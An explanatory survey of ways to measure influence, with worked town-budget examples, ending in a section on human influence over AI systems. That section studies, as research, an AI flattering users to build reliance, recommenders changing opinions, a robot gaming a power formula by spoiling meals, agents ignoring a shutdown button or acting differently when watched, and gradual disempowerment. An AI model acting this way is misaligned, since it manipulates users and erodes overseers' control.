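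The choice of horizon can reverse a comparison between two towns. Suppose residents of a neighbouring town want its budget to be a million higher, and the town immediately raises it by 0.3 million but never goes further. After one year they have three times as much influence as residents of the slower town. By the fourth year the slower town's residents have more influence, at 0.34, and after ten years they have more than twice as much as the neighbouring town's residents. Someone who needs a flood wall before next winter would prefer the neighbouring town, while someone deciding where to bring up children might prefer the slower one.

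For some questions the total over the period matters more than the position at the end. If the change in preferences lasts, the slower town spends about 4.1 million more over ten years than it would have without the change. It would have spent 10 million more if it had responded fully in the first year. A resident who cares about how many roads the town repairs in that time should compare these totals, which give her fellow residents an influence of 0.41 instead of the 0.65 measured at the end.

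A change in preferences may be temporary, even when we are interested in the distant future. Napel and Widgrén mention that an election can quickly replace a social democrat on the EU's Council of Ministers with a right-wing conservative, and that news of an outbreak of mad-cow disease has changed governments' views on farming, health and trade. If the residents' change of mind lasts for one four-year term, the budget is 0.34 million higher at the end of the term but only 0.18 million higher six years later. We should measure the effect at the end of the term to judge how far a government can shape policy while in office, and at the later date to judge the effect it leaves behind.

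When a decision is hard to reverse, the date of a preference change can matter more than how long the change lasts. If the town signs a twenty-year contract that fixes its budget, a change in preferences just before the signing may affect spending for two decades, while a change just after it has no effect until the contract ends. The influence residents have left depends only on preference changes from today onward, and it may be 0 even though their earlier preferences determined everything the town now does.

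Estimates for longer periods are also less reliable. If we know only that the town closes between 5 and 15 percent of the gap each year, the residents' influence is between 0.05 and 0.15 after one year, but between 0.40 and 0.80 after ten. Over ten years the town may also change how it sets its budget, and some residents will have left. Where the evidence covers only a few years, it is better to report the influence for each of those years than to calculate a single long-run figure from them.

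## Measures of causal strength and specificity, 2008 to 2019

The sensitivity formula measures only how far the outcome moves for whatever change in preferences we consider. Someone with a high value may still be barely able to choose among outcomes.

Suppose a resident is equally likely to want a budget of 5, 6 or 7 million. One town spends exactly what she wants. Another has only one extra project ready, a flood barrier costing 10 million. If she wants 5 million, that town spends 5 million. If she wants 6 or 7 million, it builds the barrier and spends 15 million.

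| Budget she wants (millions) | Town that follows her | Town with the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 7 | 15 |

When she goes from wanting 5 million to wanting 6 million, the budget rises by 1 million in the first town and by 10 million in the second. The formula therefore gives her an influence of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. But in the second town she decides only whether the budget changes to an amount the town has already settled, so she cannot get 6 or 7 million.

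### Causes that select and causes that trigger

In 2010, James Woodward described this difference as one of specificity. In one sense of the word, a cause is specific if it has many possible states and each produces a different state of the effect. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense, but its on-off switch is not.

Woodward was writing about biology, where the question is whether DNA plays a special role among the many causes of what a cell makes. Altering the DNA sequence can alter the product in a great many ways, while removing the enzyme that copies the DNA just stops production. Calcott's *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (2017) took up Woodward's suggestion that specificity could explain why biologists call some causes instructive and others merely permissive. A single protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part, but it acts as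 a switch for a process whose complexity comes from elsewhere. The resident in the town with the barrier is like the protein because her change of mind sets off a large project that she did not design.

### Counting in bits

In 2015 the philosopher Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed measuring specificity by the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the effect. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. If an outcome x can take several values with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the uncertainty about it is

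H(x) = Σ qⱼ × log₂(1 ÷ qⱼ)

and for a preference p that somebody sets from outside,

mutual information = H(x) − H(x | do(p))

The last term is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know which preference the intervention set.

In the town that follows the resident, the three budgets are equally likely, so H(x) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Knowing her preference removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information is also 1.58 bits. In the town with the barrier, the budget is 5 million with probability 1/3 and 15 million with probability 2/3, so H(x) is 1/3 × log₂ 3 + 2/3 × log₂ 1.5, or 0.92 bits. Her preference again determines the budget, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. For the expert who always spends 5 million, it is 0.

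A score in bits falls quickly when something else also affects the outcome. If the first town gave the resident her budget half the time and otherwise picked one of the three at random, a change of 1 million in her preference would still move the budget by half a million on average. But we would still have 1.25 bits of uncertainty about the budget after learning what she wanted, so her score would drop from 1.58 bits to 0.33.

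Mutual information doesn't require a common scale, so it would also work if the options were a park, a library and a swimming pool. But it ignores the distance between outcomes, as counting the outcomes on a menu does, and it also ignores direction. She would also score 1.58 bits with the contrary official who subtracts her figure from 10 million, although her influence over him is −1. A high score shows that the outcome depends strongly on her preferences, but we also need the formula to know whether they lead to the outcome she wants.

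### Information flow

The interventions in the definition matter because records of what people wanted and what they got can give the wrong answer. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, which a journal published in 2008, define a measure they call information flow. To find the flow from a to b, we set a from outside, giving each value the probability it normally has, and calculate

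flow = Σ p(a) × Σ p(b | do(a)) × log₂ [ p(b | do(a)) ÷ p*(b) ]

where the first sum runs over the values of a, the second runs over the values of b, and p*(b) is the average of p(b | do(a)) over all values of a. This is the same as Griffiths and colleagues' measure if their interventions set each preference as often as people actually hold it. Ay and Polani compare it to putting dye in a river and looking for the dye downstream, though they warn that flows of information, unlike flows of water, do not add up.

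In one of their examples, a variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability and two others copy it. The copies always agree, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. The flow from one copy to the other is 0, because changing one would not change the other. Similarly, the residents and the expert who follow the same flood forecast agree without influencing each other.

Influence can also fail to show up in records. Ay and Polani describe two variables that start with opposite values and swap them at every step. Suppose two neighbours, one for a bridge and one against, change sides every year. Each may be adopting the other's view from the year before, or each may be tiring of their own. The history is the same in both cases. The usual statistical measure of how much information one series transfers to another is 0 for both, because each neighbour's past already predicts their next view perfectly.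 The information flow is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 if they do not.

Their most awkward example for anyone studying preferences involves combinations that never occur. Suppose two residents read the same newspaper and always agree, wanting a library half the time and a pool the other half. The town has always built what they wanted. It may be following the first resident, or it may build what both want and toss a coin if they disagree. With the second resident's preference held fixed, the flow from the first resident's preference to the town's choice is 1 bit under the first rule and 0.31 bits under the second. Past data cannot distinguish the two rules because the residents have never disagreed, so calculating the flow requires knowing the rule.

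### Cutting the arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, took a different approach and started from what a measure of the strength of an arrow in a causal diagram ought to do. They proposed five criteria:

1. If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram must still fit the observed probabilities without them.
2. If one variable is the only cause of another and nothing affects both, the strength of the arrow between them is their mutual information.
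3. The strength of an arrow depends only on how the effect responds to its direct causes and how those causes vary together.
4. The strength is at least as large as the mutual information that remains between cause and effect once we know the effect's other direct causes.
5. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does each arrow in it.

They do not claim that every reasonable measure must meet all five criteria, but the criteria rule out several popular measures. A hall light might have a switch at each end, with each switch equally likely to be up or down. Flipping one switch always changes the light, but it turns the light on half the time and off half the time, so its average effect is 0. One person's influence, averaged over everyone else's possible preferences, can be 0 for the same reason.

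Information flow has a problem with this case too. If we vary one switch and leave the other to chance, the flow to the light is 0. Holding the other switch fixed raises the flow to 1 bit, but holding things fixed causes a different problem. Suppose a resident takes all her opinions from her neighbour and the town does whatever she wants. Once we fix the neighbour's opinion, hers cannot vary, so the flow from her preference to the town's decision is 0.

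Janzing and colleagues instead cut the arrow and feed its loose end with random values. For the town, this means replacing the resident's ballot with one drawn at random from the preferences she usually has. The strength of the arrow is the average of

log₂ [ probability of what happened, given all its causes ÷ probability of the same thing with the arrow cut ]

When the town adopts whichever of three budgets she prefers, the outcome has a probability of 1 given her preference and would have a probability of 1/3 with a random ballot. The strength is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, as before. For yes-or-no decisions, the measure gives 1 bit each to the light switch and the resident who copies her neighbour. In one of the paper's examples, older people request a vaccine more often, but it protects them less well. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection is equivalent to giving out the same number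 of doses at random.

The measure can also handle outcomes with more causes than they need. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a sender transmits several copies of one bit, and the receiver goes by the majority. Five residents who always agree about a bridge, and who are as likely to be for it as against it, form the same system under majority rule. We can replace their ballots with coin tosses one after another:

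| Ballots replaced | Chance that the decision stays the same | Joint strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 11/16 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each resident scores 0, and the five together score 1 bit. When we changed the preferences of three residents outright, their influence jumped to its full value. With coin tosses, influence rises gradually, because a toss often gives the vote the resident would have cast anyway.

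The strengths of several arrows can also add up to more than the information in their common cause. If ten towns each copy an adviser's yes or no, the ten arrows have a joint strength of 10 bits, although she makes a single choice between two options. The mutual information between her preference and the list of all ten decisions is only 1 bit. Joint strength reflects how much of the world follows her preference, while mutual information reflects how many different outcomes she can select.

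By the third criterion, the strength of an arrow does not depend on where the cause got its value, so a resident who copies her neighbour scores as highly as one who thinks for herself. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proposes a measure that drops this requirement and counts only what a variable adds to what it inherits from its own causes. On that measure, the copying resident's whole contribution belongs to her neighbour. This measure is better suited to someone who suspects that a newsletter or a wealthy campaigner is supplying the residents' opinions.

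### Probabilities compared in different ways

Many studies of influence concern a single yes-or-no result. An older family of measures for such cases compares the probability of the result with and without the cause. The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Christopher Hitchcock examined several of these measures in 2011. Dahl's M subtracts one probability from the other, while other measures divide one by the other. The psychologist Patricia Cheng divided the difference by the probability that the result would not occur without the cause, which gives the share of would-be failures that the cause turns into successes.

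These measures can rank the same causes differently. Suppose three residents each support a different project, with these invented probabilities that the town will go ahead:

| Resident | Without her support | With her support | Difference | Ratio | Cheng's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Beth | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| Cath | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.90 |

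Beth has the most influence by the difference, Ann by the ratio and Cath by Cheng's measure.

In *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, Sprenger (2016) argued that no single measure can satisfy every natural constraint. In a later version, *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, Sprenger (2017) nevertheless favours the difference that an intervention on the cause makes to the probability of the effect. One condition in the proofs is that strengths should multiply along a chain. If a resident's support raises the chance that the council backs a bridge from 0.2 to 0.7, and the council's backing raises the chance of a bridge from 0.1 to 0.9, the two differences are 0.5 and 0.8. Her support then raises the chance of a bridge from 0.26 to 0.66, a difference of 0.4, which is 0.5 × 0.8. The two ratios are 3.5 and 9, which multiply to 31.5, but the ratio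 for the whole chain is only about 2.5.

The ratio has a further drawback as a measure of influence. If we measure how much each woman's opposition raises the chance that her project fails, the ratios are 1.04 for Ann, 1.67 for Beth and 10 for Cath, which reverses their order, while the differences stay the same. A person's influence over whether a bridge gets built should not depend on whether we describe the outcome as building the bridge or not building it, so the difference is the safer choice here.

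### Bourrat's two kinds of specificity

In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* (2019), Bourrat objected that "specificity" can refer to at least two things, and that attempts to formalise it had mostly captured only one. That one is the range of effects a cause can select, which mutual information captures. The other is a one-to-one match between cause and effect, as when an enzyme acts on a single substance.

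Bourrat's measure adds the uncertainty about the effect when we know the cause to the uncertainty about the cause when we know the effect. It is 0 for a perfect match, as in the town that follows the resident. The town with the barrier scores 0.67, because two times out of three the budget is 15 million, and then we cannot tell whether the resident wanted 6 or 7 million.

The two measures can rank residents differently. Suppose one resident is equally likely to want any of six budgets, and her town offers three, each of which serves two of her possible wishes. Another resident is equally likely to want either of two budgets and gets whichever she wants. The first has the wider range, at 1.58 bits against 1 bit. But each budget she gets could reflect either of two wishes, so she scores 1 on Bourrat's measure, while the second resident scores 0 because each budget matches only one wish. *On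 Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) uses both measures together to tell permissive causes from instructive ones.

Bourrat's figure also depends on how finely we describe what people want. If we record only whether the resident in the town with the barrier wants more than 5 million, her score improves from 0.67 to 0, while the mutual information stays at 0.92 bits. Philosophers use the term "proportionality" when they discuss how much detail a description of a cause should contain. In *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, Gebharter (2023) reports that many authors consider the notion ill-defined, and tries to make it precise with the same information-theoretic tools.

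### The assumed distribution of preferences

Every value in bits depends on how likely we think each preference is. Suppose the resident whose town follows her wants a budget of 5 million with probability 0.98, and 6 or 7 million with probability 0.01 each. The mutual information falls from 1.58 bits to 0.16, although the town would still adopt whichever of the three budgets she wanted. She now scores far below the resident with the barrier, who can get only two budgets but whose preferences we took to be equally likely.

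One way to remove this dependence is to use the distribution of preferences that maximizes the mutual information. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. It is 1.58 bits for the town that follows the resident, however rarely she changes her mind, and 1 bit for the town with the barrier. If everyone else's preferences stay fixed and chance plays no role, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of outcomes on Basteck and Lojkine's menu.

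Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as measuring factual influence and capacity as measuring potential influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because data seldom show what happens under rare values of the cause. That is a sound reason when the aim is to explain past budgets, but it is less persuasive when the aim is to find out whether residents could change the budget if they came to want something new, since they have rarely or never wanted it before. If the town has rules and keeps to them, we can work out the capacity from those rules. If we have only records, and residents have always wanted a budget of 5 million, the mutual information is 0 whether the town would have matched any budget they wanted or ignored them completely.

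## Human influence over AI systems and over societies that use them, 2020 to 2026

People cannot list everything they will want from an AI system before they switch it on, so they need to know whether it would still serve them if they wanted something else. Since 2020, several AI safety researchers have tried to define and measure how much the behaviour of a system, or of a society, depends on what people want.

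### Goals a person might have had

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed comparing what a person could achieve with a system switched on and with it switched off. Suppose she can cook soup or an omelette for herself, and a kitchen robot, once on, always makes pizza. For a set of goals G, Turner calls a system non-obstructive if, for every goal g in G,

value of g with the system on ≥ value of g with the system off

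Each value is calculated on the assumption that she acts as she would if g were her goal. A person who likes pizza best gains from the robot, but a person who likes soup best used to get soup and now gets pizza. A robot that cooks whatever she asks for passes the test for all three dishes.

The result depends on which goals are in the set. If G contains only goals that rank pizza first, the pizza robot passes, although her preferences no longer affect what she eats. Turner therefore wanted a broad set, because people do not know their own goals exactly and should be able to change course. He left out goals that any system must obstruct, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI system. We might also leave out goals we would be glad to see blocked, such as maximising torture. No formula determines which goals to include, so the researcher has to judge which ones people might reasonably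 come to have.

Whether a system passes the non-obstruction test depends partly on what would happen if it were off. If people would die without the system, one that kills them passes. The result also depends on people's abilities, since someone clever enough to outwit a hostile system would lose nothing by switching it on. A system can pass by hiding and doing nothing. Non-obstruction therefore shows whether people keep the influence they would have had without the system, but not whether they have any influence over the system itself.

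Turner used the idea to explain why researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them and do not manipulate them. If people can correct a system, they can still pursue many different goals after switching it on. Manipulation reduces that range. If a shopper who asks for advice would end up with blue shoes whatever she wanted at first, Turner would suspect that the adviser had manipulated her.

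### Scoring obedience with two dishes

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a numerical measure of power in 2024. In its simplest form,

power = E[ v(x(v)) − v(x(v′)) ]

where v and v′ are two sets of values picked independently from the same distribution, x(v) is the outcome if the person holds v, and v(x) is how good outcome x is according to v. Like Görlach and Motz's measure, it judges both outcomes by one set of values.

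Suppose a robot can make soup or pizza, and a person is equally likely to prefer either. Her favourite is worth 1 to her and the other dish 0. If the robot obeys her, the meal she gets, x(v), is always her favourite, so it is worth 1. The meal that somebody with randomly drawn values v′ would get is her favourite half the time, so it is worth 1/2 to her on average. Her power is the difference, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If the robot always makes pizza, both meals are worth 1/2 to her on average, so her power is 0.

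Harms's full formula separates what she wants from what she does about it. Write x(w, a) for the meal she gets if she has values w but places the order that somebody with values a would place. Then

power = E[ v(x(v′, v)) − v(x(v′, v′)) ]

Her real values are v′ in both terms, and only the order she gives changes. If the robot ignores orders and works out her favourite meal from her face, her power is still 1/2 by the simple formula but 0 by the full one, because nothing she does affects the meal. Harms therefore agrees with those who see power as an ability, and would imply that a servant whose kindly master anticipates his every wish has no power.

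Harms drew the values from a fixed distribution that favors simpler ones. If he had used the person's actual values and she always preferred soup, v and v′ would be the same and her power would be 0 even with an obedient robot. An AI system trained to raise her power could then succeed by making her tastes more random.

In a follow-up the next year, Harms reported that maximising this formula could be disastrous. Suppose the robot can also spoil a meal, and a spoiled meal is worth −10 to everybody. To maximise the formula, the robot compares her order with what she really wants, spoils the meal if they match, and serves the order if they don't.

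| What the robot does | Value of the first term | Value of the second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves what she orders | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always serves pizza | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ignores the order and goes by her face | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Spoils the meal when the order matches her wishes | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

In the second term the order always matches her wishes, so the meal is always spoiled. In the first term it matches only half the time, and otherwise she gets the dish that v favours, so the average is −4.5. The robot that spoils meals therefore scores eleven times as much as the obedient one. Real people usually order what they want, so this robot would spoil their food almost every time.

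Harms subtracted the second term so that a powerless person would score 0, but a system can raise the score by making that term very low. Without the second term, the obedient robot scores 1 and the spoiler −4.5. But a system with unclear instructions would then score best by pursuing whatever most of the possible values favour, which might include gathering power for itself. Harms also considered picking the person's real values separately in the second term, which gives the spoiler 1/4 and the obedient robot 1/2 in the meal example. He thought this version was too complicated and distrusted the remaining minus sign, so he recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary example.

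### Values that the system changes

Before he found this error, Harms already knew that an AI system could raise a person's power by giving her different values. He therefore multiplied the gain in power, compared with a system that does nothing, by a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if her likely values are the same as if the system had done nothing.

This rules out too much. A conversation about the history of philosophy might change her mind in ways she welcomes, but it would lower the score. Suppose an advertiser would persuade her to prefer pizza if the robot did nothing. If the robot blocks the advert, she still prefers soup and the robot's score falls, even if she asked it to block the advert. The robot might score higher if it persuaded her to like pizza.

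One commenter suggested allowing the system an ordinary amount of influence over a person. If she asked for a philosophy lesson, the system would avoid both the lesson least likely to change her mind and the one most likely to. Harms thought this might work but worried that a system could use up its allowance by letting a propagandist influence her. Nobody in the discussion had a formula that separated welcome changes of mind from unwelcome ones.

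The result also depends on when we measure her values. If every moment counts equally, an order she gave on Monday keeps its weight after she cancels it on Tuesday. The system may also have a reason to refuse to shut down, because she might want something later and the formula treats many future wishes as possible. Harms preferred to focus on the present and compare her values with what they would be if the system froze for a moment. The robot could then block the advert, since a minute's inaction would hardly change her tastes. Another commenter asked whether a system that served only today's wishes would alter itself to keep serving those wishes tomorrow. Harms tentatively answered that it would do so only if her orders showed that she wanted this.

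### What an objective gives a system reason to respond to

Everitt and colleagues work out which behaviour a system's objective rewards, whereas Turner and Harms start from how the system behaves. They add two kinds of variable to a causal diagram, one for the system's decision and one for the quantity it is trained to maximise. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal decision rule responds to it.

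Researchers have proved that a diagram can show where response incentives are possible. The test first deletes any arrow into the decision from information that cannot help the system achieve its objective, given what else it knows. A response incentive on a variable is possible if a chain of arrows still leads from that variable to the decision, and impossible otherwise.

One example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and school. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and school affects grades. Gender affects neither, so we delete the arrow from gender to the prediction. The chain from race through school to the prediction remains, so the best predictor may respond to race even though race is not an input. If the university stops using school as an input, this chain disappears.

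Everitt and colleagues mention that an incentive to respond may be desirable for a shutdown button. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how many meals it cooks, and a button press tells it nothing about that number. The robot can then ignore the button without losing reward, so it has no incentive to respond. If its reward also depends on whether it stops when someone presses the button, it can have such an incentive.

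An AI system can have a response incentive without doing what people want. If it chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible, it has an incentive to respond to its users' opinions. But the posts also affect opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so it may have an incentive to change those opinions too. For example, it might show posts that provoke strong emotions, because emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues call the incentive to change opinions an instrumental control incentive. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original opinions. This removes the incentive to change opinions, though the system might still change them as a side effect. Harms's similarity score instead penalises the change itself.

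The method can show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. It needs a correct diagram and covers one decision at a time, although the causal games described earlier extend such diagrams to several players. A trained system may not follow an optimal rule, so experiments are needed to find out what it responds to.

### Experiments on shopping and negotiation

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave language models shopping tasks and varied the order, prices and ratings of the products. The order significantly affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product listed by 90 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku disfavoured it by about 35. The models also responded more strongly than people to the products' attributes, and a modest difference in price or rating often almost decided the models' choices. Newer models may behave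 differently.

An agent that follows the order of a list responds less to its user's preferences. In a hypothetical example, an agent choosing from a list of two products buys the one its user wants 80 percent of the time if that product is listed first and 40 percent of the time if it is second. Averaged over the two positions, she gets what she wants 60 percent of the time. But if product A is listed first, the agent buys A 80 percent of the time when she wants A and 60 percent of the time when she wants B. Changing her preference therefore changes the probability of buying A by only 20 percentage points, and most of her success comes from luck with the order.

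In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people could use AI in negotiations as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. Delegating gave them the least control and produced the highest welfare, but 107 participants preferred the adviser, 47 the delegate and 37 the coach. Some of those who explained their choice mentioned trust and control. These preferences do not show how much influence each arrangement gave people, because the study compared kinds of assistance and did not test how outcomes changed when people wanted different things.

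*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines the user's role more directly, by adding a simulated user who takes part throughout a negotiation between AI agents and studying how this changes the results and the agents' behaviour. The experiment varies whether the user is present, but not what she wants. None of these three experiments measures how far an agent's results move when a user's or voter's preferences are changed, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one that does.

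An experiment that changes people's preferences and measures how outcomes respond should be easier to run on AI agents than on a town. According to *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, benchmarks in which an agent negotiates for a user represent that user only by a description written beforehand. A researcher could change the price the description asks for, leave the rest unchanged, and run the negotiation again many times. Because nothing else has to happen to change the preference, this would avoid the side effects that make it hard to intervene on a real resident's preferences. The result would show how much influence the description has, which may differ from a real user's influence, since a real user might explain herself badly or change her mind halfway through without telling the agent.

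### Influence lost by taking advice

A person can also lose influence gradually while remaining free to ignore everything an AI system tells her. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who asks for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and after a year she can no longer find the route herself.

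Oberman's model uses a number ε, the probability that she follows the advice in a given round. Otherwise she acts as she had planned. The number changes over time:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast her reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message increases it. Flattering messages, for example, might have a high η.

Suppose that in each round she chooses between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Without advice, she always chooses the hard one. If the system always recommends the easy one, she does the hard task with probability 1 − ε. Oberman defines her power as what she can guarantee under the worst possible messages, which here is 1 − ε per round. He likens this to Pettit's account of domination. If the system always recommends whatever she would have chosen, she does the hard task every time, but her power is still 1 − ε. By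 the sensitivity formula, her influence is 1 if the advice follows her wishes and 1 − ε if it ignores them.

Oberman then asks when a system would benefit from making her more reliant. In one version, she gives the system approval in each round, and she gives more when she relies on it more. A flattering message lowers her approval by 0.1 now but raises ε by 1 percent of its remaining distance to 1. Each unit of ε adds 1 to her approval in every later round, and the system discounts approval by 5 percent for each round of delay.

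In a session of 15 rounds, a flattering first message brings in about 0.097 of later approval, slightly less than the approval it loses. In a session of 16 rounds, it brings in about 0.102. If the system resets between sessions, the best policy therefore includes flattery in the longer sessions but never in the shorter ones. If the conversation never ends and the user's reliance does not fade, the best policy is to flatter her for 64 rounds, until ε reaches about 0.47, and then stop. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and Oberman calls his equation for ε a caricature. But the example shows that testing a system before release can miss the problem, because her reliance is 0 at that point and every later message may look harmless.

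Short sessions remove the reason to build up a user's reliance, but they don't limit reliance if she already trusts the system when she starts. A fixed limit on ε restricts how much control she can lose from then on, but it cannot undo earlier harm. If the limit is 0.05 and the system keeps recommending something irreversible, her chance of not having done it after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08.

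The model leaves out several ways in which a system could affect her:

- **Changing what she wants.** Oberman relates ε to Dahl's definition of power, and the shrinking guarantee to Bachrach and Baratz's second face. He leaves the shaping of wants, which Lukes emphasised, to future work.
- **Loss of skill.** If she forgets how to find her way, her own plans become worse, and resetting the system does not restore them.
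- **Using advice to make her own plan.** She might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and take a different road. Since this gives her more options, leaving it out can make her guaranteed loss look larger than it is.
- **Effects on society.** The people who would set and enforce a limit on ε may rely on the same systems.

### Societies that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures broadly satisfy people's preferences for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. Institutions also need people to work and think for them, so they cannot neglect people entirely. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

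If AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply than people, people's preferences have less effect on outcomes. Workers lose wages and so have less to spend as consumers. Strikes matter less when employers can replace strikers with AI systems. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that keep people in charge may lose business to firms that don't.

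On the sensitivity definition, people in general lose influence if a change in what they all want would change outcomes less than before. Suppose a town's main employer needs 500 workers, who will leave unless it pays for the clinic they want. If the workers came to want a school instead, the employer would pay for that. Once machines replace the workers, what they want no longer affects what the employer pays for.

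People can benefit from being needed without gaining influence. An employer who needs healthy workers might pay for a clinic even if the workers didn't want one. If machines replaced them and the clinic closed, they would be worse off but would lose no influence over the clinic, since they never had any. Kulveit and colleagues define the alignment of a society as how far it satisfies what people want, which this literature would call congruence. They write in the abstract of their paper that reliance on people produces implicit alignment with human "interests", and the conference version, *Position* (2025), uses "preferences" instead. But they define disempowerment as being unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which is closer to sensitivity.

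People could also become better off while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people decide how to spend 70 of them. If they move a tenth of their spending from cars to parks, they redirect 7 percent of output. Later the economy produces 1,000 units, of which people control 100 and AI systems control the rest. People are over 40 percent richer, but moving a tenth of their spending now redirects only 1 percent of output.

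Their influence, measured in units, has risen from 7 to 10. This measure is better for judging whether people can have their parks. The share matters more for what happens to the economy as a whole, including the land and energy that people and AI systems both use. Kulveit and colleagues warn that competition for such resources could make even necessities unaffordable, so a fall in relative influence might eventually reduce welfare too.

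People might notice that they are losing influence and try to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in another, because companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. They describe what could happen, and the stable shares of labour and consumption they cite are not evidence that it has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while human influence gradually declines. If progress stalled while institutions still needed many workers, part of the process by which people lose influence would stall too.

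To detect such a loss, researchers could check whether policy moves less after a given change in public opinion than it used to, excluding opinion changes whose causes also affect policy directly. This check would miss any influence lost because AI systems shaped what people want, as the town manager's newsletter did.

People can hand decisions to AI systems without permanently losing influence over those decisions. Suppose the five residents let an AI system set the town budget, but a majority can take back control at any annual meeting. If they all come to want a million more and the system ignores them, their influence on this year's budget is 0. If they vote to take back control at the next meeting, their influence on the following budget is 1. But if the town has dismissed its staff and nobody else can run its services, the vote may change nothing, leaving their influence at 0 in every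 later year. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about this kind of loss, which people could not reverse even if all of them wanted to.
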